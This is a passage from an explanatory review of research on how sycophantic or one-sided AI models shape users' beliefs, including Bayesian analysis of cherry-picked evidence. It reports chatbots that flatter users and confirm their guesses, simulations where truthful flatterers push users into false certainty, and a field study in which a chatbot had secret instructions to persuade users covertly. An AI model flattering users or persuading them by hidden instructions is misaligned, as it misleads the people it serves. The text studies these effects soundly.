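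The fact-checking chatbots in He and colleagues' study are the main reason for doubt. Badges showed people which way the sources leaned, and most people identified the chatbots' politics correctly, but both chatbots still changed people's trust in headlines. People may reasonably discount a brief against the flats more than a fact-check, though, because the brief doesn't claim to weigh the evidence, whereas a verdict that a headline is false can be correct whoever gives it.

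Other differences could make the experiments understate the effect. A chatbot told to affirm someone's views in a short conversation may mention a few facts, whereas a brief is almost all facts, and in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment it was the facts that mattered. The experiments also assigned agreement to people at random, including many who would never have asked for it. Those who do ask might be more receptive, as in the perceptual task where people leaned towards their first choice only when they selected the evidence themselves. Or their views might already be so strong that they have little room to move. A resident who rates the flats 1 out of 7 can't give a more extreme answer, although she can become more certain of it.

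The effect of an agreeing chatbot probably looks larger when compared with a chat about pets than it would if compared with the protest group's page.

The measurements also came very soon after the conversations. Rathje and colleagues compared attitudes before and after a brief chat, and Cheng and colleagues tested a single interaction. Participants in the study by He and colleagues finished everything in about 20 minutes. Jacob and colleagues followed up with some people within a week, but only to interview them, not to measure a change in attitude.

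A shift of 2.68 points could therefore disappear by the next morning, or build up in someone who consults an agreeing assistant every day. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University who was not involved in Cheng and colleagues' study, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a person interacts with a model, so its effects may compound. Compounding is more plausible for flattery than for arguments about a car park, because the resident's tenth brief against the flats would mostly repeat the first nine.

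## Should a reader who ordered the argument be swayed by it?

The resident who typed "write the case against it" knows that the assistant left out whatever favours the flats. Suppose its brief is accurate and cites three studies in which new blocks of flats made traffic on nearby streets worse. Whether those studies should count for something, or for nothing because the assistant would have argued any side, depends on how the assistant found them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much difference this makes.

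### Three studies and the odds

In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a traffic study supports the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so a single study is only a rough guide. A newcomer to the street starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. One supporting study, picked at random, multiplies those odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Three such studies multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, which raises the newcomer's probability to 77%.

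But if she asked for three supporting studies, the assistant did not pick them at random, and she has learned only that it could find three. If there are so many studies that it could have found three like these whether or not the claim is true, both chances are 1, the ratio is 1, and she should stay at 50%, even if the studies are good.

A small literature changes this a little. If only ten studies exist, the chance that at least three support the claim is 99% if it is true and 83% if it is false, so getting three supporting studies should raise her confidence in the claim to 54%.

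She would learn more by ordering both sides and asking for the full count of studies on each. If six of the ten studies support the claim and four oppose it, the four cancel four of the six, and the remaining two raise her odds to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%. Without the count, two briefs with three studies each would have left her at exactly 50%, because the assistant was as likely to be able to write them if the claim was false as if it was true.

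Most of what the resident reads will not be a study with a known error rate, but some facts are strong evidence even when they were picked to support one side. Suppose the brief quotes a council survey that found the car park full every evening. It matters less that the assistant was looking for objections, because it could not truthfully have quoted that survey if the car park were usually half empty. By contrast, it could have written a paragraph about "the character of the street" for any street in the country.

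### When the best case is weak

A one-sided search can also give evidence against the side it was meant to support. Suppose the newcomer asks for every supporting study, knows that ten studies exist, and gets three. The other seven must have found the opposite, so her belief should drop to 16%. The same three studies have now justified beliefs of 77%, 54%, 50% and 16%.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) makes the point with a biased coin. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The listener's belief that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Yudkowsky also imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond, who can say only true things but can leave some out. In the comments, he argued that the buyer's confidence should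 rise with each point the arguer makes and then fall sharply when the arguer stops, because he evidently had nothing more to add.

Where an assistant stops is less revealing, because it usually stops at a conventional length or at the number of points the user asked for. If the resident asks for eight objections, she will probably get eight, even if only four are any good. She could learn more by asking for only the strongest objection, though a weak answer might just mean that the assistant has no information about her street.

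Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing any unwelcome argument just because somebody selected it. Someone annoyed by an argument usually knows the subject, and so already knows the best points on their own side. The resident is in this position after three months of campaigning. A brief against the flats would mostly repeat what she knows, but one in favour would supply points she is missing, so she should give its facts close to their full weight. The newcomer has more reason to be wary of both briefs.

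People can draw the right conclusion from a weak case, at least in a game. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more than five inches. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each could show the judge one. The first won if the judge said "longer", and the second won if the judge said "shorter". A six-inch stick from the first contestant looks like mild evidence for "longer", but if it is the longest of the five, the average is probably below five inches.

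Before judging, participants predicted which sticks each contestant would show. Two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. When these participants then saw a weak stick, their belief in that contestant's side fell to about 35 on a 100-point scale. Among the remaining third, belief stayed at 50. Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were concentrating.

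The judges also knew how many sticks there were and how long a stick could be. Few people know how many objections there are to a block of flats or how strong an objection could be, and an assistant's fluent prose can make an argument look stronger than it is.

Weak evidence can also lower belief for worse reasons. Brown University (2011) describes research in which people given weak evidence for a prediction thought the predicted outcome less likely than people given no evidence did. One example involved a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid or electric car. Nobody in that example was choosing evidence to win a case, so the drop looks like a mistake.

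### Do people make the correction?

Selection neglect is treating evidence picked to support one side as if it were a fair sample. In the closest classic test, *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996), 137 students read the background to six legal disputes. In one, a union official was suing a drugstore whose manager had him arrested for trespassing during a routine visit. Most students also read arguments from one side or both. All the students then estimated how many of 20 people who had read both sides found for the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the right number.

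The instructions said repeatedly that the 20 had seen both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, so a student who had read only the official's case could have guessed most of the store's reply.

| What students read | Estimated votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Background and plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Background and both sides' arguments | 11.3 | 11.1 |
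| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Background and defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 |

Students who read only one side leaned towards it. Although they had more to be unsure about, they also gave slightly narrower ranges than students who read both sides, apparently because a single coherent story feels more certain than two that conflict.

The effect on accuracy was less consistent. Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments made larger errors than those who had read both sides, but students who had read only the defendant's were as accurate as those who had read both. This was probably luck, because even students who had read both sides overestimated the votes for the plaintiff, which averaged just under ten, and a bias towards the defendant happened to offset that error.

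Spoken arguments had a stronger effect. When Brenner and colleagues showed another 203 students videos of actors arguing two of the cases for nearly four minutes a side, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to 4.9. In the written cases, the gap was widest when both sides had persuasive arguments of about equal strength. When people ask an assistant to argue one side of a public controversy, both sides will often have such arguments.

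Asking students one question before they estimated the vote removed more than half of the bias. The question was whether they expected the unseen arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the two sides' readers was 7.1 votes among students who weren't asked and 2.7 among those who were. On average, those who were asked expected the unseen case to be only slightly weaker, so they had a reasonable opinion of the other side but hadn't used it until then. Most also said they would be more confident after reading both sides, which is the opposite of what the ranges in the earlier experiments showed.

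These students had no stake in the cases, and the researchers chose which side they read. The students were also predicting other people's votes, and a student might predict those wrongly while judging more calmly who deserved to win.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used numbers instead of arguments. Participants in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them more numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. If someone guessed high, it showed all the remaining numbers above 100, and added low ones only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

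In one round, people who guessed high saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while two numbers stayed hidden. The hidden numbers had to be below 100, so counting each as about 70 gives the best estimate, 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group, the computer showed a 70 for each hidden number, and the median answer was 110.

Over all eight rounds, the average belief was about halfway between the correct answer and the average of the visible numbers, but few individuals were consistently halfway. Only about half of the participants stuck to one method closely enough for Enke to classify them reliably, and 87% of those corrected either fully or not at all. Some people seem to discount properly while others don't discount at all, so "people discount too little" may be a misleading summary.

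Practice with feedback did not help. The arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since almost 80% of those asked could say what a batch of numbers all above 100, or all below it, would average. Enke's explanation is that people never thought of the hidden numbers. In support, a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut neglect from 0.5 to 0.3 on average, on a scale where 0 is a full correction and 1 is none. People also neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, even if the correction itself was no harder. By the same logic, a long, detailed brief might leave the resident with less attention for what is missing from it.

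People also neglect selection when they learn from one another. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players could see others' results.

Like an assistant that argues on request, Enke's computer supplied material to fit a stated view, by a rule the user knew. But its users had not asked for the slant, and they could work out almost exactly what was missing. The resident did ask for it, and she cannot easily reconstruct the other side. Her request is still on the screen and might work like Enke's hint. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) offers somewhat encouraging evidence that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent and instructions makes it less persuasive, but the people in that study had not written the instructions themselves.

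### Examples chosen to fit the guess

Someone who asks a directional question or mentions a hunch may not realise there is anything to correct. Batista and Griffiths base their argument about such readers on a simple model. The user forms beliefs about several hypotheses from a little evidence and tells a chatbot one of the hypotheses as a guess. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and replies with examples drawn from the world. After enough examples, the user settles on the truth, provided it was among the hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot replies with examples that would be typical if the guess were right.

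Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis is the same after the chatbot's reply as before it:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is the evidence the user started with, and d₁ is the chatbot's example. The reason is that users voice each hypothesis with a probability that matches how strongly they believe it, so on average the chatbot gives examples in the proportions users already expected.

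Individual users still grow surer of their own guesses. If 100 newcomers each started at 50% on whether the flats would worsen traffic, about half would end up nearly sure that they would and the rest nearly sure that they wouldn't. The street's average would still be about 50%, so a survey that reported only the average wouldn't show the change.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of the 2-4-6 puzzle with GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then chose the next sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", it might offer 8-10-12 if instructed to confirm the guess, or 2-8-14 if instructed to contradict it. Both sequences fit the real rule, so the chatbot could follow either instruction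 without giving false information.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked (no special instruction) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Another version, instructed to praise participants' thinking but free to choose its own sequences, led 11.8% of people to the rule.

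Users of the ordinary chatbot, which had not been told to confirm their guesses, did about as badly at finding the rule as users of a chatbot that had, and both groups grew more confident. Users shown random sequences did far better. Sequences chosen to contradict the guess helped less than one might expect, and their advantage over confirming sequences could be due to chance. One reason may be that an example that contradicts one guess often fits the next. A person who sees 2-8-14 can drop "increases by 2" and adopt "increases in equal steps".

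Most people who saw random sequences still failed to find the rule. Their large loss of confidence suggests that they benefited mainly by learning they had been wrong. That is less pleasant than being agreed with, and 16% of this group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

Batista and Griffiths point out that the puzzle is abstract and has no stakes for the participants. Political beliefs might be harder to shift, or models might be even more likely to avoid offending users about them. They also note that matching the user is often correct in creative work. A speech against the flats is partly creative work, and the resident could reasonably complain if the assistant sent her a random sample of considerations. Their result applies more directly to her question "what are the harms of it?", if she takes the reply as a survey of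 the effects.

### A flatterer that may only tell the truth

An assistant limited to true statements may still lead a careful user far astray. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain why long conversations had left some people convinced of outlandish things, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Each round of their simulated conversation has four steps.

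1. The user states an opinion, voicing each side as often as she believes it. At 70% confidence, she takes that side seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each has a three-in-five chance of pointing towards the truth, the same odds as the traffic studies above.
3. With some probability, called π, the chatbot flatters her by choosing the reply that best supports what she just said. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
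4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A flattering chatbot that can invent facts will obviously mislead people, so the interesting case is a flattering chatbot that has to report one of the two real facts. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false.

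In the first version of the model, the user assumes that every reply is picked at random. Restricting the chatbot to the truth made false certainty less common. It still became more common as π rose, and even at π = 0.1 it was more common than with an impartial chatbot. At the model's odds, a user who starts at 50% passes 99% once she has heard 12 more facts on one side than on the other. As she begins to lean, she voices that side more often, which gives the chatbot more chances to support it. This feedback loop would deepen selective exposure, and here it requires neither falsehoods nor a user who wants to be right.

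They then simulated a user who suspects flattery. She knows how a flattering chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters (π), so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and updates her estimate as the replies come in. False certainty became much rarer, but once π reached 0.2 it was still more common with a truthful flatterer than with an impartial chatbot. For this user, the truthful flatterer was more dangerous than the one that made things up, probably because selected truths are harder to tell apart from ordinary evidence.

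The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the title therefore needs qualifying. The trusting user calculates perfectly but is wrong about where her evidence comes from. The suspicious user is right about what kind of source she has but unsure how bad it is. Neither knows, as the resident does, that the assistant will pick for her side every time (π = 1 in the model).

Chandra and colleagues did not simulate a user who knows this, but one can work out from their numbers how she should respond. Suppose she asks for a supporting fact, and the assistant looks at two facts and reports a supporting one if it can. It will find one 84% of the time if her claim is true and 64% of the time if it is false. If she starts out 50% confident, a supporting fact should raise her confidence to 57%, not to the 60% that a randomly chosen supporting fact would justify, and a failure to find one should lower it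 to 31%. If the assistant can look through hundreds of facts, it will almost always find a supporting one, so her confidence should hardly change when it does.

Her knowledge also limits how often she can go badly wrong, a protection the trusting user lacks. If a reader knows exactly how the assistant picks its facts and updates correctly, she will be mistaken no more than one time in a hundred when she is 99% sure. So if she starts at 50% and her claim is false, an assistant restricted to true facts can bring her to 99% confidence in the claim in at most one conversation in 99, however it chooses the facts.

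Real readers may know how an assistant chose its facts and still behave like the trusting user. The students in Brenner and colleagues' study knew they had read one side, and Enke's participants had passed a test on how the computer chose its numbers. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose long conversations with chatbots had drawn them into false beliefs. Both men carried on even after they came to suspect the chatbot was flattering them.

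## When do assistants loosen beliefs instead?

Chandra and colleagues' simulated users tended to grow certain of whatever they had begun to believe. Schwardmann and the economist John Conlon looked for a similar effect in real people who took advice from a chatbot and found the opposite. The chatbot sided with users more often than not, yet people who consulted it ended up further from their first inclination than people who decided alone.

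### Advice that flatters and still moderates

About 1,500 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how much to put into a stock fund, or how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions but not others, they then chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, starting from an editable ready-made message that stated their leaning.

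Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards a higher choice with people who leaned towards a lower one. The table gives the gap between the two groups' final decisions.

| Before deciding, people had | Share of the chatbot's points that supported their leaning | Gap between the camps (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| A chat with an ordinary assistant | 62% | 0.81 |
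| A chat with a more sycophantic assistant | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary assistant closed about a fifth of the gap, and both camps moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in ten of the 30 decisions, by a fairly lenient statistical standard, and widened in only one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, about three-quarters were less sycophantic than this chatbot, so it was not unusually restrained.

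Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% had predicted the opposite, that the advice would push the camps apart. They had just been asked how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have brought that risk to mind.

Sycophancy did have an effect, since the more sycophantic assistant left the gap almost as wide as it would have been without a chat. With the ordinary assistant, something else must have outweighed sycophancy, and Conlon and Schwardmann think it was information. On decisions with a correct answer, people who chatted made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The camps also moved closer in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. If two people lean opposite ways because each has misunderstood the same problem, explaining the problem to both will bring them closer.

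This is surprising because the chatbot gave each camp more points for its leaning than against it. If people had simply added these up, the camps would have moved further apart. The researchers found no sign that people gave more weight to unfamiliar opposing points, which could have explained the result. They suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it.

Suppose one neighbour thinks the flats would bring 10 extra cars to the street and another thinks 50. The assistant's best estimate is 30, but it shifts its answer by 5 towards the view of whoever is asking, so it tells the first 25 and the second 35. If both know about this habit and otherwise trust the assistant, they correct for it and arrive at 30. If the assistant shifts its answer by 15 while they still allow for only 5, it tells them 15 and 45, and they settle on 20 and 40. This halves the gap between them but doesn't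 close it. In the same way, the more sycophantic chatbot may have flattered people more than they were used to.

People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less, as one would expect if experience teaches users to discount flattery. But the frequent users also found the chats more useful, so they may just have taken more of the advice. Enke's experiment also casts some doubt on the explanation, because people in it knew the exact rule that selected their numbers and still corrected only about halfway on average. The evidence that users discounted the flattery is mostly indirect, though there is fairly good evidence that information brought them together.

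Nobody in this experiment asked for a one-sided argument. The ready-made message was much closer to the resident's "I think it's a terrible idea, am I right?" than to "write the case against it". Still, the results allow a rough guess about the effect of a requested argument. Across the decisions and both versions of the chatbot, each extra percentage point of supportive material was associated with a gap between the camps about 0.011 standard deviations wider. If that relationship stayed linear up to 100%, a purely supportive answer would push the camps apart by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly as much as the ordinary assistant brought them together. This guess goes well beyond the data, and users who had asked for a one-sided answer might discount it more than users who hadn't.

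In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Schwardmann and Conlon wrote that AI advice "depolarizes choices". Most of the decisions were economic problems that participants had probably never considered before, not the political questions that "depolarizes" suggests. The researchers warn that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views on matters tied to their identity, and the resident's campaign against the flats may be one of these.

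### The Financial Times and its simulated users

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times claimed in March 2026 that social media drive people to political extremes and that chatbots may nudge them back. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes his article and notes that it drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. But he measured what chatbots answered, not whether anyone changed their mind.

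James Rosen-Birch describes Burn-Murdoch's method in a critique for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them opinions based on the survey, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each simulated user's new opinion as a weighted average of the original opinion (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%).

Under this formula, a simulated user who starts at 2 on a seven-point scale and gets an answer at 4 moves 20% of the way, to 2.4. The formula assumes that any answer nearer the centre will move the user towards the centre, but a real person at 2 might ignore the answer or argue with it. Rosen-Birch also objects that the 20% figure has no basis in the research Burn-Murdoch cited, which tested how far chatbots could shift real people when instructed to persuade them.

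The analysis is still evidence about the chatbots' answers. If a chatbot gives moderate replies even to users with extreme opinions, it is at least not giving them more extreme material. But the simulated users only discussed issues with the chatbots. If they had asked for the best case for their own side, the chatbots would presumably have provided it, and the averages could have been very different.

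### One open argument and eight weeks of hints

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared open and hidden persuasion in a field experiment. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The issue was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.

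After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly split people into three groups for another eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of basic income. It could slip in a sentence or two when the conversation turned to something like jobs, taxes or automation, but no more than once per conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

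That one conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the eight weeks of hints, a shift that could easily have been chance. Both figures come from a yes-or-no version of a single question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month. The researchers created that version after seeing the data. On the full set of three questions, the open argument moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the hints did (0.034).

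The hints did so little partly because people rarely saw them. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Even among people who got an argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. When basic income came up, the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

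Timing probably exaggerated the contrast. People answered the questions right after the open argument, but many in the stealth group had last seen a hint weeks earlier. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered a chance for a hint within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had offered one within a week. These people weren't randomly selected, so the difference only suggests that the effect fades with time.

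Velez and colleagues planned to check opinions again four weeks later but dropped the follow-up, so nobody knows how long the 21-point shift lasted. Their earlier test on the same service gives some idea. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

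The result of the open conversation is encouraging for somebody who asks for the other side's case. People rated the chatbot much more biased, and much more intent on persuading them, than one that talked about autumn, but it still shifted their views. So the resident could ask for the case for the flats, know that it was one-sided, and still come away less opposed to them. She might move less than most, because the open argument seemed to have a smaller effect on people with stronger views, although that finding depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

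Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. But a user who requests an argument starts such a conversation voluntarily, and how much that matters depends on how often people make such requests. According to Anthropic figures they cite, politics, policy and social issues made up only about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

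The experiment is less informative about slow drift towards what a user already believes. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the hints' effect built up over time, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence against small influences compounding, because even the people with the most chances averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks. The hints also always opposed the user's view and concerned a single policy. A sycophantic assistant, by contrast, could agree with the resident about the flats, her neighbour and her employer, all subjects she would raise herself.

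### Ordering the other side's case

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the death penalty experiment in which students had judged studies by whether they liked the results. Asking some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, like a judge, made little difference. The researchers told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite. These students no longer favoured the study that supported their view, and no longer reported moving further towards their own side.

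Asking people to be fair probably fails because they think they already are. Asking them to consider the opposite gives them a specific task. If the resident reads a study showing that new flats worsened traffic, she can ask herself whether she would have trusted it if it had found no effect. An assistant could prompt her to do this, but it can't do it for her.

In their second experiment, the researchers asked people to choose questions for learning about a stranger's personality, a task in which people tend to ask leading questions. This time the materials brought the opposite possibility to mind without telling people to consider it, and this too worked better than asking them to be unbiased. A requested brief in favour of the flats could do the same, since the resident would read the argument about rents before judging anything else.

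Earlier experiments went further by having people argue for a position themselves. Janis and King (1954) had students give informal talks from a prepared outline, on subjects such as how many cinemas would survive, while other students listened. On two of the three subjects, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the talk's position than the listeners' did. Psychologists call this self-persuasion.

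Janis and King suspected that people change their opinions more when they improvise an argument. In 1956 they had students read a text about military service, then had some improvise a talk based on it and others read it aloud. Those who improvised changed their opinions more, though both groups voiced the argument. Greenwald and Albert (1968) found a possible reason. People remembered arguments they had made up better than those someone else had written, and thought their own were more original.

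A resident who types "write the case for the flats" leaves the improvising to the assistant. If the early experiments apply, she would gain more by drafting the case herself and asking the assistant what she missed.

### When the assistant does the writing

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied a case between writing an argument oneself and requesting one. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set up the assistant to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

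People's posts and their answers to a later survey both leaned towards the assistant's side. The researchers had chosen a subject on which they thought few people had entrenched views, so the resident's view on the flats would probably be harder to change.

When someone argued strongly for one side, the assistant tended to continue in the same direction, whatever its initial instructions. To keep it on its assigned side, the researchers had to insert a further hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such an instruction, a similar tool would probably have helped most people write more of what they already thought.

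In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people write with such a tool. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. People spent much of their time reading suggestions and deciding whether they agreed, instead of thinking of something to say and then finding the words. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out their own ideas, and writers then developed what they had been shown. Topics the assistant had raised were more likely to appear in the finished text, even after the researchers accounted for words people had accepted directly.

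People may still persuade themselves to some extent when they co-write with an assistant, because they elaborate on its suggestions in their own words. But the assistant strongly influences what they persuade themselves of, and they do not notice. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. The resident who asks for a complete brief knows where its ideas came from, but does even less of the thinking.

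Losing that effort may matter less than the experiments of the 1950s suggest. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that included a chatbot designed to ask questions so that people would convince themselves. Neither personalised messages nor deeper conversations worked better than a single basic argument, and attitudes shifted by only about 2.5 to 4 points. If this holds for the resident, a finished brief may change her mind about as well as a chatbot that draws the arguments out of her. Whether she would remember the arguments as well is a separate question, and it might matter more at a planning meeting.

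How the brief is written also matters. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate how strongly they believed claims before and after reading an AI's response. For opinions, the response was equally likely to support or oppose the person's view. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes. Very confident responses also shifted the strength of people's beliefs, but were less likely to make them change sides. When the AI sounded unsure, people more often moved against its position, in many cases because they had misread which side it was on. A brief for the flats that is full of local detail and admits some doubt is therefore probably more likely to loosen a reader's belief than one that insists the case is overwhelming.

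People may also be more receptive to an opposing argument from a machine than from an opponent. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people who believed an AI had written the message were more willing to look for further information about opposing arguments and felt less hostile towards the other side. The resident may find it easier to read the case for the flats from an assistant than from the developer, who stands to profit. But she still has to ask for it, whereas people in these experiments were shown the message without asking.

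### Squaring this with the agreeing chatbots

Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots told to agree made users' political attitudes slightly more extreme, but a chatbot without that instruction did not clearly do so. This partly reconciles their results with those of Conlon and Schwardmann, whose sycophantic assistant brought decisions closer together. Ordinary answers apparently contain enough facts and opposing points to offset their flattery, at least on average.

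Removing those opposing points would make an answer more like a requested brief. In the decision experiment, 23% of even the more sycophantic assistant's points went against the user's leaning, whereas the resident's brief against the flats might contain no opposing points. On this reasoning, the comforting results about ordinary advice apply when she asks "should they build the flats?" but provide little evidence about the effect of asking an assistant to "write the case against it".

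*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) also offers reassuring evidence about ordinary information-seeking. People in Britain researched political topics with Claude, GPT-4 or Mistral, or by searching the internet. Prompting the chatbots to be sycophantic or persuasive did not change the beliefs people formed, compared with standard versions. Perhaps people trying to learn the facts of a subject pay less attention to the chatbot's opinion of their views than people discussing abortion with it.

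None of these experiments let people choose which side the assistant argued. A resident who asks for the case for the flats because she has begun to doubt her view may be easier to persuade than a randomly chosen person, and one who only wants to rebut it may be harder to persuade.

Whether assistants seem to loosen beliefs also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who had chatted made more moderate choices but were also more confident that they had chosen well. So an assistant can move someone towards the middle and leave them surer of their new position than they were of the old one, which isn't quite what people usually mean by loosening a belief.

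*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4. The researchers instructed it to strengthen people's views on issues such as housing and immigration, to weaken them, or to talk about something other than politics. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the chatbot could increase it. Rathje and colleagues also found that chatbots that disagreed with people lowered their certainty, but in their experiment chatbots that agreed raised it. That increase was small enough that another experiment could have missed it.

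The difference matters if the resident asks for both briefs. Rathje and colleagues' agreeing and disagreeing chatbots changed how extreme people's views were by similar amounts in opposite directions, which suggests that the brief for the flats would roughly cancel the brief against them. If chatbots can weaken confidence but not strengthen it, she would end up less sure than she began, whichever brief she read first.

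## Do measures against sycophancy reach requested arguments?

Researchers who try to reduce sycophancy usually start with a user who states an opinion, as the resident does when she writes "I think it's a terrible idea, am I right?", and look for ways to stop that opinion from changing the answer. Their methods may or may not also help with "what are the harms of it?" or "write the case against it", depending on what the methods change. To judge this, it helps to know why assistants agree with people at all.

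### How training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and developers train assistants on people's preferences. The assistant writes several answers to a prompt, and people choose the ones they like better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives each answer a score. Developers then train the assistant to write higher-scoring answers while keeping them fairly close to what it would have written before this training.

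Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this changes the rate of agreement. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

Here β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and the score gap is how far agreement outscores correction. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, agreement scores one point higher, and β is 1. Training then raises the rate to 54%. If correction scores one point higher instead, the rate falls to 14%. If the assistant almost never agreed before training, the rate changes little, for example from 1% to just under 3%.

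Raters do seem to have this bias. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (not the Sharma of the search experiments) studied it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Shapira and colleagues report that raters in the study were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

Reward models don't always favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. For the rest, picking high-scoring replies made agreement rarer. But those questions had right answers, and a rater couldn't mark down the resident's opinion of the flats as a factual error, so agreeing replies may well score higher more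 often on requests like that.

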